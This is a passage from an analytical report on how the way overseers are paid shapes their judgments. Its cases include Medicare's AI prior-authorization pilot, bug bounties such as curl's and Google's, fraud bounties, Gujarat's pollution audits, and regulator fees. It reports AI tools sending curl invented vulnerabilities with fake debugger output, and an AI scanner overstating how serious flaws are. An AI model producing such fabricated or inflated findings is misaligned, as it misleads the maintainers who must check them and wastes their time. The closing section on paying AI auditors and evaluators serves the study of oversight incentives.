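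According to Hanson, Medicare pays its regular contractors the cost of their reviews, not a share of the spending they refuse, so the older programs are evidence for advance approval but not for paying reviewers by the denial. The better argument for the new payment is that it costs CMS nothing unless a firm produces savings, and that it gives firms a reason to invest in technology that a contractor whose costs are covered might not buy. Nobody has yet shown that this makes the reviews better.

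Critics think the incentive is too dangerous when a patient's treatment depends on the decision. EFF points to research showing that AI recommendations often sway the people who are supposed to check them, which would weaken the clinician's review. It also argues that a quality penalty of 5% to 10% is too small to discourage bad denials. The worked example above suggests that this is right for expensive treatments but less clear for cheap ones. Some doctors and patients object mainly to the red tape, and *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that they described the trial as "horrendous".

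An internal planning document from June 2025, which EFF obtained, lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances among possible additions to the program. Wrongly denying cancer treatment could do far more harm than wrongly denying a knee operation, but the payment formula is based on the price of the treatment, not the harm of refusing it. Under the current rules, CMS would have to rely on audits and the threat of removal to make the firms more careful.

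### Congress and the program's funding

In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, concluded that CMS should have sent Congress the notice launching WISeR before it took effect. GAO treated the notice as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress vote to overturn new regulations. According to Hanson, GAO also found that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the firms. The finding concerned procedure, so it did not settle whether the firms had made good decisions.

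Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, proposed a resolution to repeal the program. *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the Senate voted 46 to 50 along party lines in July against taking up the resolution. Some Republicans also opposed the program. In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR or any similar program in traditional Medicare.

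That bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the program running. The law expires on December 11, 2026, so lawmakers could add the ban to whatever replaces it. Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, and a House Democratic task force on health costs has recommended ending the program.

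## Bounties for software flaws and for fraud

Medicare's AI reviewers earn money from a denial unless somebody later reverses it. With a bounty for a software flaw or for exposing fraud against the government, the payer judges the finding before paying. The payer can easily refuse to pay for a false report, but somebody first has to take the time to establish that it is false.

### From a report to a reward

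Suppose a customer of an online shop discovers that changing a number in a web address reveals other people's orders. She sends the shop a report explaining how to repeat this. The shop's engineers triage the report, which means they check whether the flaw exists, whether it threatens security and how serious it is. The shop rewards only the first valid report, so someone who sends the same finding a day later gets nothing.

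Google and some other large firms run their own bounty programs, and several now also pay for flaws in AI systems. Most companies use a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, according to *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026). The company sets the rewards and decides which products are covered, while the platform sets the rules for taking part.

In the terms of the earlier model, each report is a flag, and a wrong one has a reversal rate close to 1 because triage comes before payment. This should make bounties an unusually safe form of payment per catch. But the model assumed that the overseer bears the cost of handling its flags. Here the payer bears that cost, and the researcher bears only the cost of producing the report, e. If the reward is S and the report has a probability p of being valid, sending it pays when

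p > e / S

If the reward is $500, a report that took $100 worth of work is worth sending only if it has at least a one-in-five chance of being valid. If AI cuts the work to $1, a one-in-500 chance is enough, and at that rate someone else has to read 499 invalid reports for each valid one.

Checking a report can cost hundreds of times more than producing it. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take $128,000 of engineers' time, so each finding cost about 9 cents to produce and would cost about $36 to check.

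A false bug report does less harm than a false fraud finding. It wastes the time of the people who check it, but nobody is fined or loses a tax refund because of it.

### What Google got for tripling its top reward

The best evidence that larger bounties buy better findings comes from Google. In July 2024 the company raised the top reward in its main program from $31,337 to $101,010, the first substantial change in more than a decade. This maximum applies to "Tier 0" targets, where a flaw could have worldwide effects. Rewards in the lowest tier stayed the same.

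In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), Wang, Banchio and other Google researchers examined the 957 distinct flaws that outsiders reported to Google's program in 2023 and 2024. After the program raised its rewards, it received about 13 more flaws a month, a rise of about 37%. There was no significant change at two smaller Google programs that had kept their rewards the same.

The number of reports might have been rising anyway. To test this, Wang and colleagues fitted one trend line to the months before the reward increase and another to the months after, then measured the gap between them in July 2024. If everything else changed gradually, a sudden jump would probably come from the new rewards. For all flaws together, the jump was about 10 a month, with a margin of error from 8 fewer to 28 more. For Tier 0 flaws, it was 2.3 a month and statistically significant. This is fairly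 good evidence that the money brought in more of the most valuable flaws, but not that it caused the whole 37% rise.

The study also calculates elasticities, the percentage change in the number of flaws found divided by the percentage change in the average payment. An elasticity above 1 means that the number of flaws found grew by a larger percentage than the average payment.

| Type of finding | Flaws a month, before and after | Average payment, before and after | Elasticity |
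|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.5 → 4.7 | $5,064 → $13,017 | 1.34 |
| Flaws of high or critical severity | 9.9 → 15.3 | $2,292 → $7,558 | 0.24 |

For Tier 0 flaws the elasticity was 7.24, with a margin of error from 2.2 to 32.4. The response was clearly strong, but the range is too wide to be much help in setting a budget.

A general increase in rewards can be expensive. Google's monthly bill for severe flaws rose from about $22,600 to $115,900, while it received 5.5 more reports of them a month. If the new rewards caused the whole increase in reports, each additional one cost about $17,100, because Google also paid more for those it would have received anyway. That could still be worthwhile if a serious breach would cost millions.

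A small group of newcomers found many more flaws than earlier newcomers had, and established researchers found more of the valuable ones, but the number of new researchers joining each month hardly changed. None of the most productive newcomers had come from another Google program. Some may have come from the programs of other companies, which had not raised their rewards. If so, those companies lost some of the work that Google gained.

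The study counts only valid flaws, after removing duplicates. Wang and colleagues show that the larger rewards improved what Google caught, but they do not say whether the rewards also attracted more false positives. Most reports to Google never lead to a valid flaw. Wang and colleagues also deliberately ended the main analysis in 2024, before AI tools changed how people look for flaws.

An earlier analysis of HackerOne data, which Oyama and colleagues cite, found that larger rewards typically had little effect on the number of reports submitted. The two results are compatible if most researchers have other motives, such as reputation or curiosity, while a few professionals seek out the larger rewards.

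### curl before and after its bounty

curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet. It runs on phones, cars, televisions and servers, with perhaps 30 billion installations. The project began paying for security flaws in April 2019. Stenberg, in *curl bug-bounty stats*, an account by curl's founder and lead developer of the first five and a half years, calls the bounty "an astounding success".

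By then the project had received 477 reports. It confirmed 73 as security flaws, or about 15%, and another 92 as ordinary bugs. One was still under review, and the rest, about two thirds of the total, were false positives. Stenberg did not consider these a serious problem, because the team could dismiss most of them within minutes, but he warned that a long, plausible report about a nonexistent flaw could take far longer.

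The project also had a small financial incentive to accept reports. A fund called the Internet Bug Bounty had taken over paying the rewards, and it gave curl 20% of the money for each one. This doesn't seem to have made the team too quick to believe reports, perhaps because each confirmed flaw also gave the team more work.

In May 2025 curl received the kind of report that Stenberg had worried about. It described an attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, a protocol for web traffic, with demonstration code and debugger output. But the supposedly faulty function did not exist, and the debugger output was fake. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports on a talk in which Stenberg estimated that the share of genuine reports had fallen from one in six to one in 20 or 30.

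Rewards ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, and Stenberg blamed this range for reporters labelling everything critical. He tried requiring people to declare whether they had used AI, but they soon stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little.

The curl project ended its bug bounty at the end of January 2026, after paying more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. In its announcement, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said that bounties gave people "too strong incentives" to invent problems.

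The reports then improved dramatically, as Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, describes, although there were more of them than ever.

| Period | Bounty? | Volume of reports | Share confirmed as security flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | Yes | About 6 a month | About 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | More than double earlier years | Below 5% |
| March and April 2026 | No | About double 2025 | 15% to 16% |

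### Why curl's recovery says little about money

When curl ended the bounty, it also left HackerOne. It took reports through the code-hosting site GitHub for a while, then returned to HackerOne in March. Because of these moves, the table doesn't establish that removing the money removed the dishonest reporters. Stenberg dates the improvement from the return to HackerOne. Early data from the first days of February had suggested to him that ending the bounty might make little difference.

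AI tools were also getting much better. Stenberg found that almost every report in April involved AI, including the good ones. People who had once sent invented flaws might now be sending real ones because their software had improved. Maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including the Firefox browser, told him they were seeing the same trend. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, pays bounties. If report quality rose at projects with and without bounties, better tools are the more likely explanation.

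A more useful test would compare projects that kept their bounties with similar projects that ended them, over the same months. It would also need to separate entirely false reports from reports of real but harmless bugs, because better AI could reduce the first group while increasing the second.

The case does show that a project can be flooded with reports without paying for them. By May 2026, curl was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate (Stenberg, 2026, *The pressure*). At one count later that year, the project had confirmed 81 flaws in 2026, almost as many as it paid for during the entire bounty, though it had offered no reward since January (Stenberg, 2026). Another maintainer at Stenberg's talk said that reports to a project that had never paid a bounty had risen by 600%.

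Nearly all the flaws are minor, and as of May, nobody had found a high-severity one since 2023. Yet checking a report can take hours to days, and a well-written one generally takes longer than an obvious fake. The maintainers stopped accepting reports for all of July. *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026) calls this possibly their best decision in a long while. No emergency arose, though Stenberg could not yet know whether attackers had found anything in the meantime.

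The reports stayed infrequent in early August, but in October about 10 arrived each day during one stretch, according to Stenberg's weekly report of October 24, 2026. By then, reports of invented flaws had almost disappeared, Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop*. Instead, AI tools were trying combinations of settings that no real user would choose and calling each surprising result a vulnerability. The project began handling all but the most serious reports in public, hoping volunteers would share the work, Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*.

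In November, Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl 45 supposed security flaws at once. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts.

| Verdict | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaw | 5 | 11% |
| Real bug, but no security risk | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The last report got the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the flaw it warned about. But 41 of the 45 reports identified a real defect, so the scanner was good at finding bugs even though it judged their importance poorly. The project had also recently tightened its definition of a minor security flaw, so the 11% can't be compared directly with the earlier rates. Anthropic earned no bounty from these findings, so exaggeration can persist even when it isn't rewarded.

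The load has continued. According to Stenberg's weekly report of December 5, the project had 19 confirmed flaws waiting for its next release and had postponed reviewing another 25 findings from Anthropic.

### Making it costlier to report

Platforms have responded by making reports more expensive to send, or less profitable for people with poor records. Oyama and colleagues collected examples, including some that individual companies or projects introduced for their own programs.

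| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Deposit | Cantina requires a deposit with each report and keeps it if the report is spam or careless AI output |
| Cap | Immunefi allows newcomers one report a day until one of their reports earns a reward |
| Proof of concept | GitHub requires a working demonstration of the flaw |
| Track record | Node.js, a software project, blocks researchers who have no record of valid reports on HackerOne |
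| Withheld payment | Sherlock does not pay researchers whose past reports include too few valid ones |
| Ban | Bugcrowd permanently bans people who send low-effort reports in bulk |

A deposit addresses the problem most directly. If the researcher also loses D when a report fails, sending it pays only when

p > (e + D) / (S + D)

In the earlier example, where AI had cut the cost of a report to $1, a $36 deposit would raise the chance of success needed to break even from one in 500 to about one in 14. It would barely deter someone with an even chance of earning $500. But the payer decides who loses the deposit, so unfair decisions could drive away good researchers. Cantina refunds deposits on rejected reports that it considers sincere.

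Proof-of-concept rules can exclude genuine flaws. The security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys, which work like passwords, but reviewers closed the reports without payment because they wanted proof that someone could exploit the keys. Getting that proof would have required breaking into a system. AI has also made demonstrations much easier to produce, so this rule probably deters fewer people than it used to.

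HackerOne gives researchers a reputation score. They gain 7 points when a company accepts and fixes a flaw, lose 5 when it finds that the report does not apply, and lose 10 for spam. A report that is informative but needs no action does not change the score. This gives honest researchers a reason to be careful, but anyone can escape a bad score by opening a new account unless the program also restricts newcomers.

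Reputation may also influence the reviewers. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied 9,942 public HackerOne reports and found 259 pairs with nearly identical wording but different outcomes. The researcher with the higher reputation got the better outcome in 60% of the pairs and the worse one in 25%. In the rest, the two researchers had equal reputations. Favouritism could explain this, but successful reports also raise a researcher's reputation score, so people with better outcomes would tend to have higher scores even if reviewers never looked at the scores. Similar wording can also hide important differences, such as what an attacker could do on each website.

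The same study tested whether AI could do some of the reviewing. OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, accepted 91% of the valid reports but also 72% of the invalid ones. For one common type of flaw, Zheng and colleagues then showed it similar past reports, with reviewers' reasons for rejecting the invalid ones. It then identified 86% of invalid reports, up from 29%, but rejected 11% of the valid ones. If a filter did equally well at a project where 15 of every 100 reports were valid, reviewers would have to read only about 26 of the 100, but the filter would discard one or two reports of real flaws.

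### When the rules hurt the company they protect

A rule that discourages researchers doesn't deter attackers, because they never send reports. Oyama and colleagues modeled the effect on a company when researchers and attackers race to find the same serious flaws. A researcher joins only if the expected reward covers the cost of taking part, so stricter rules reduce the number who search. The company then has fewer reports to process and fewer rewards to pay, but attackers find more of the flaws first.

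In their main example, stricter rules cut the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. Whether the company gains depends on how much it was spending on processing reports. The table converts the example's results into percentages of the company's total costs from serious flaws, which include breaches, rewards and processing.

| Share of costs that went on processing reports | Change in total costs under the stricter rules |
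|---|---|
| 0% | +9% |
| 12% | +0.4% |
| 22% | −6% |
| 30% | −12% |

The company breaks even when processing makes up about 13% of its costs. If breaches are more expensive, the rules have to save more on processing to be worthwhile. A company can also reduce the number of reports by lowering its reward. In the main example, a company that always sets the best possible reward never gains from the platform's rules.

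Platforms might not notice the damage. With fewer competitors, each remaining researcher's chance of being the first to find a given flaw rises from 1.7% to 2.3%. Average earnings and success rates can therefore improve while researchers as a group find less.

Oyama and colleagues suggest a cautious test a company could run on its own records. A rule has definitely helped if its savings exceed the fall in valid serious reports multiplied by the cost of one exploited flaw. If an exploited flaw costs $1 million and the company receives five fewer such reports, the rule must save over $5 million to pass. The test assumes that attackers find every flaw researchers miss, so a rule that fails it may still be worthwhile.

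The paper acknowledges a large gap in its model, which contains no worthless reports. The model therefore leaves out the benefit of stopping spam, which is why the platforms introduced the rules. In its main example, attackers also win most races against researchers, though criminals exploit only a few percent of publicly disclosed flaws. The rules would look better under more realistic assumptions, or if attackers and researchers mostly find different flaws. The model is most useful as a warning that fewer reports do not by themselves mean a rule is working.

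The model also fits curl poorly. In the model, the company bears the losses from its own breaches, whereas a breach of curl would mostly hurt the people and firms that use it for free. Unpaid or underfunded maintainers have to process the reports, so a month without them can be sensible for the maintainers even if it leaves users slightly less safe.

### Private claimants and public data

The US False Claims Act, which lets private parties sue for fraud on the government's behalf, offers much larger rewards than most bug bounties. The defendant must have cheated the government knowingly. The claimant files in secret while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take over the case. Claimants usually receive 15% to 25% of the recovery if the department takes over and 25% to 30% if they win without it, or $150,000 to $300,000 of a $1 million recovery.

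The typical claimant used to be an insider, such as a hospital employee who had seen false bills. Many are now "data miners", who have never worked for the company they accuse and use software, including AI, to search public records for suspicious patterns. *AI Data Mining Is Changing FCA Enforcement* (Maxman and St. Julien, 2026) reports that private claimants filed a record 980 cases in fiscal 2024 and about 1,297 in fiscal 2025, 32% more. They had filed more than 780 in fiscal 2026 by May. According to the Justice Department, data miners have accounted for more than 45% of all cases since fiscal 2024.

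Pandemic loans were an obvious target for data miners because the government published the borrowers' names. The department has reported about 840 settlements and judgments over pandemic relief, worth more than $850 million in total, or about $1 million each on average. Not all of these cases began with data miners, but they show how much money a correct match can bring in.

An accusation of fraud is much harder to check than a software flaw. If a researcher sends a short program that makes curl crash, a maintainer can run it and see the crash, whatever the researcher's motives or reputation. If a data miner shows that a five-person firm received a loan meant for a firm of 20, the owner may have lied, but a bank clerk may also have typed the wrong number. Repeating the search would produce the same mismatch without showing which explanation is true. Finding that out requires payroll records,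 interviews and perhaps a trial. Michigan's software treated a mismatch in wages as deliberate fraud.

A demonstration doesn't settle every question about a software flaw either. Most of Anthropic's reports to curl described real defects, but the maintainers still had to judge whether an attacker could use them. The evidence was easy to test, though, and the maintainers could reach a decision without investigating anybody. A company facing a false fraud claim may need lawyers long before a court dismisses the case. Maxman and St. Julien, who work for a law firm, advise companies to look for innocent oddities in their public data and document the explanations in advance. Honest companies would therefore bear some of the cost of data mining even if nobody sued them.

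The Justice Department has tried to keep the useful cases and discourage the rest. In April 2026 it invited data miners to explain how their methods find fraud. It expects them to understand the rules of the program in question, consider innocent explanations and show why the pattern suggests a knowing lie. It can also ask a court to dismiss a case even if the claimant objects, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that judges should nearly always agree. A claimant who proceeds without the department and loses a clearly frivolous case may have to pay the defendant's legal fees. These powers resemble triage and a deposit, but the department has to investigate a case before it knows whether to use them.

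There is decent evidence that rewards help expose fraud. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied corporate frauds and found in 2010 that employees had revealed 41% of those in health care, where False Claims Act rewards are often available, but only 14% of those in other industries. Health care may differ in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. Jetson Leder-Luis examined Medicare spending after several successful whistleblower cases, which settled for a total of about $1.9 billion. He estimated that the decline in fraudulent billing saved Medicare about $19 billion over the following five years. Because he chose successful cases, the result does not show what an average claim achieves.

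This evidence mostly concerns insiders, who know things the government does not and may lose their careers by speaking up. A large reward compensates them for that risk. Data miners take much less personal risk and work from records that the government already has. They contribute the search itself, which the Justice Department could have its own analysts do without giving up a share of the recovery. Paying outsiders makes more sense if the department would not otherwise search, or if the outsiders are much better at it.

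## Regulators and auditors paid by those they oversee

An auditor hired by the company it inspects is likely to flag too little, because it may lose the client if it reports a problem. Bug hunters, by contrast, are paid only when they find something.

### When a flag costs the overseer money

In the earlier model, the overseer earned S from each flag. Here S is negative. Suppose flagging a client costs the overseer f in future business on average, on top of the handling cost c. If it loses nothing by staying silent, it will never flag anyone, however good the evidence. Let q be the chance that somebody discovers a violation the overseer left out, and v the penalty when that happens. Flagging then pays when

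p > (f + c) / (qv)

The table shows the overseer's threshold when c is $10 and v is $500.

| | Omissions come to light 10% of the time | Omissions come to light 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| A flag loses $90 of business | Never flags | 0.4 |
| A flag loses no business | 0.2 | 0.04 |

A payer can therefore protect the overseer's income from angry clients, make omissions easier to discover, or do both. Doing both could make the overseer flag clients too readily. At a threshold of 0.04, it flags clients it is 95% sure are innocent, because this formula has no penalty for a false positive.

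Omissions are harder to discover than false accusations. A driver who gets a wrong speeding ticket knows it and has a reason to complain, but a factory that gets a false clean report has every reason to keep quiet, and people living downstream can't tell that the report is false. Unless somebody repeats the overseer's work, q stays close to zero. The overseer also gains nothing from checking carefully, since all it can produce is a finding the client doesn't want.

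### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Economists tested a remedy in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. Since 1996, a High Court order has required many of its dirtier plants to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution and report to the state pollution board. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that looked strict on paper, in which an auditor could lose its certification for a false report and could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row.

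The plants chose and paid the auditors. The plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost around 40,000. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the samples.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to change the system at about half of 473 plants, which they picked at random.

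| | Old system (240 plants) | New system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Back-checks | None that auditors knew about | 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees in the second year |

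A back-check is an independent repeat of a sample of an auditor's work. Staff from engineering colleges arrived unannounced, typically 10 days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. Near the end of the experiment, they also visited some plants under the old system without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare the two groups.

In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, whatever they found. The average stayed at 45,000, so the bonus did not raise the total cost. Medicare's recovery auditors can also earn an accuracy bonus, but their fee depends on how much they recover.

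### What the old auditors left out

Under the old system, the auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for smoke particles, but the back-checks found 59% over it. Most of the auditors' readings were suspiciously close together, between 75% and 100% of the limit, which was low enough to pass but not so low as to stand out.

| Share of particle readings just under the limit | Auditors | Back-checks |
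|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

The back-checks did not show the same cluster just below the limit, as they would have if plants had been aiming there to save money on pollution control.

Across all pollutants, back-checks under the old system found 56% of readings within the limit, while auditors reported about 85%. The new system cut this 29-point gap by 23 points, or about 80%. The share of violations that auditors hid fell from roughly two thirds to about one in seven.

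Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Their reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show a reading within the limit under the new system, so better auditors do not explain the result. A stricter comparison of these firms, which subtracts the back-check readings, finds a difference in the same direction but is too imprecise to be conclusive.

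About 30% of plants filed no report in a typical year, and the dirtiest plants may have been the least likely to file. But the two groups filed at similar rates, and when Duflo and colleagues adjusted for the kinds of plants that filed, the effect on false reports fell from 23 percentage points to 19, which is still large.

### Cleaner water, mostly at the dirtiest plants

About six months after the last audits, a survey measured pollution at both groups of plants, including those that had not filed reports. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Nearly all of the improvement was in water, and the change in air pollution could easily have been chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the study, describes a 28% cut in "air and water pollutants", which obscures that difference.

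The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the improvement came from plants far above it. This fits how the board punishes violations. It ordered a power cut or threatened closure in more than 70% of its responses to readings over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of those to readings up to one and a half times the limit. An honest report therefore put a very dirty plant at much greater risk of severe punishment. Honest auditing probably would have achieved little if the board had ignored the reports.

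A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also account for part of the estimated effect. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine because the same plants had long records of violations.

The estimated extra cost of the new system is about $1,300 per plant, and the estimated benefit of lower pollution is $7,300. Both figures are tentative, and the cost estimate leaves out what plants spent on running their pollution controls.

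### Which change made auditors honest

The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment of auditors, the central fund, the higher fee and back-checks. Every plant under the new system got all four, and there were too few plants to test each one separately.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. If plants can still choose their auditor, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with back-checks. If auditors are assigned at random but the fee is too low, they cannot afford to take samples. Without back-checks, they can collect a higher fee and still invent readings. The new fee was about 21,000 rupees higher on average, but doing the work properly cost about 26,000 more, so the raise alone gave the typical auditor no reason to be honest.

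The bonus started a year later, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling from one visit to the next, but it rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the other plants, just as the bonus began. The bonus probably made auditors more accurate, but nobody randomised its timing, so another change at the start of that year could have caused the rise.

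Back-checks may also have had a separate effect. Auditors working under the old system had no reason to expect one, but after a surprise back-check they seem to have reported more accurately at other plants under that system. Duflo and colleagues treat this finding as tentative.

The experiment lasted only two years. Over a longer period, back-checkers and auditors might get to know each other and start to collude. Pollution is also unusually easy to check, since a second person can take another sample from the same pipe. Rechecking whether a company's accounts are misleading would be slower and leave more room for honest disagreement.

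### What Gujarat kept and what it dropped

3ie, which helped to fund the experiment, reports in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that the pollution board approved the reforms in 2012 but needed the High Court's permission and introduced them only in January 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, and plants pay a fixed fee, whereas in the experiment the researchers raised the money themselves.

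As of 2019, the board had not introduced on-site back-checks. Officials instead read the audit reports, but reading a report cannot reveal a number that is invented but plausible. A former official told 3ie that the board had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions and left the rest for later. A lack of staff or money, or resistance from the auditors, might explain this.

Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees without back-checks, a combination the experiment never tested. Under random assignment, an auditor no longer loses business by reporting a violation, but without back-checks, omissions are again unlikely to be discovered. An auditor could keep the fixed fee and skip the sampling, or take a bribe for a clean report. The reform may still have helped, but the 80% fall in false reports during the experiment is not evidence of how much.

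Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered versions of the scheme but did not adopt them, partly because they had no system of outside auditors to reform.

In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national Environment Audit Rules that require auditors to be assigned to projects at random. The rules leave the size of the fee and how it is paid to later guidelines. They also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" among an auditor's duties, which seems to allow companies to choose their own auditors.

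### What the fee depends on

Many regulators also get money from the companies they oversee. How much this encourages leniency depends on when the company has to pay and whether it can switch to another regulator.

| Type of fee | What the overseer gains by being lenient | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Due whatever the outcome | Nothing directly | Application fee for a new drug in the US |
| Due only on approval | The fee itself | US patent fees for grants and renewals |
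| Can go to a rival | Future business | Credit ratings before 2008 |

Even under the safest of these arrangements, an industry that supplies much of an agency's budget may influence it, but the agency does not lose money each time it says no.

### A patent office that earns more by saying yes

The US Patent and Trademark Office charges applicants for examining an application, then charges again if it grants the patent and several more times if the owner wants to keep it in force. It collects none of the later fees if it refuses the application, so it has a financial incentive to grant patents, similar to that of the 19th-century naturalisation clerks.

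Frakes and Wasserman (2013), in *Does Agency Funding Affect Decisionmaking?*, argue that relying on fees from granted patents encourages the US patent office to grant extra patents. They compared more than two decades of decisions across applicants of different sizes and different technologies. The office favoured the applications likely to earn it the most, namely those from large companies, which pay full fees, and those in fields where owners usually renew their patents.

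This pattern is suggestive, but it does not show which patents the office should have refused. Large companies may also hire better lawyers and file stronger applications. Examiners need not be thinking about money when they read an application, since managers could produce the pattern through the guidance they give.

The patent office also uses fees from patents it has already granted to help pay for examining new applications, so it can run short when costs rise. In *The Failed Promise of User Fees* (2014), Frakes and Wasserman find that the office responded to such shortfalls by favouring some technologies over others, with higher grant rates or shorter waits.

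One remedy is to charge more for the examination and depend less on later fees. A higher fee at the start could deter inventors with little money, so Frakes and Wasserman (2016) suggest subsidising small applicants from a special fund.

In the model, a wrongly granted patent is an omission that is unlikely to be discovered. The applicant is happy with it, and the people it harms may not learn of it until the owner demands a licence fee or sues them, by which time the patent office has collected its money.

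### Drug fees and deadlines

Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new drugs. A company owes the same application fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug. Critics still thought the law made the agency too dependent on the industry, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008).

The law also required the FDA to act on 90% of applications within 12 months or face funding cuts, and in 1997 Congress shortened this deadline to 10 months, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Deadlines May Compromise Drug Safety by Rushing Approval* (2008). Important new drugs had a six-month deadline. The FDA could meet a deadline by either approving or rejecting a drug, so the law rewarded fast decisions rather than lenient ones.

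Defenders of the fees say they ended long delays by paying for more reviewers. Patients who need a drug suffer while they wait for it, so a slow agency does harm even if it never approves anything dangerous. Harvard News Office (2008) reports that Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has criticised the deadlines, agrees that they made approvals faster.

Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) tested whether the speed compromised safety, using approval times for new drugs from 1950 to 2004. After the law took effect, approvals bunched in the last two months before a deadline. Drugs approved in those two months were up to five times as likely to be withdrawn later or need a serious safety warning as drugs approved at other times, according to *News briefs*, a summary for clinicians. One drug approved just before its deadline was the painkiller Vioxx, which came off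 the market in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

The drugs that missed the deadline caused fewer problems. If drugs that take longer to review were simply more dangerous, one would expect these drugs to have caused at least as many. Rushed checking is therefore a plausible explanation, though reviewers may also have missed deadlines because they had found a problem and were fixing it. The FDA disputed the study and prepared a rebuttal, according to Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?*.

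Even if Carpenter and colleagues are right, their evidence is more against the deadlines than against the fees. Congress could set the same deadlines for reviews funded by taxpayers, or collect the fees without setting deadlines. Psychiatric Times reports that the three researchers recommended relying more on staff and less on deadlines, which they thought would keep reviews just as fast without the added risk. Fees that are due whatever the outcome could pay for those staff.

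### When the overseen can go elsewhere

A company that can choose its overseer can replace a strict one instead of complaining about it. Gujarat's plants could do this under the old system, and so can AI companies that pay for outside evaluations of their own models.

American banks can similarly choose between a state and a federal charter, and state supervisors generally collect fees from the banks they charter. State and federal supervisors take turns examining some banks at fixed intervals. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare how both treated the same bank under the same rules. Federal supervisors downgraded a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did.

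The comparison is unusually clean because the banks did not choose which supervisor examined them each time. It shows that state supervisors were more lenient, but not that fees were the reason. State supervisors may have had fewer staff to find problems, or they may have worried more about the local economy, which could suffer if a downgraded bank lent less.

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the main agencies collected their fees from the borrowers they rated, and a borrower who expected a poor rating from one could try another. Moody's and S&P were for a long time the only large agencies, until Fitch grew into a serious rival. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as Fitch grew, the other two gave higher ratings that were worse at predicting default. This is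 what one would expect if agencies feared losing customers, though other changes in the same years may have contributed.

Duflo and colleagues cite two further studies that support this explanation. One compared an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the borrower-paid agency probably had more business at stake. The other examined one agency's ratings of complex bundles of debt, and found that the team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more commercially minded team that issued them. The gap between the two predicted later downgrades.

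In 2008 the credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, to charge for their ratings upfront. An agency could then collect its fee even if the borrower disliked the rating, but the borrower could still take its next bond to a competitor.

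## How AI auditors, monitors and red teams are paid, and how they could be

An AI company that wants an outside evaluation can usually choose its evaluator, much as a borrower chooses a credit rating agency. It also decides how much of its system the evaluator can see. These choices matter more for some kinds of oversight than for others.

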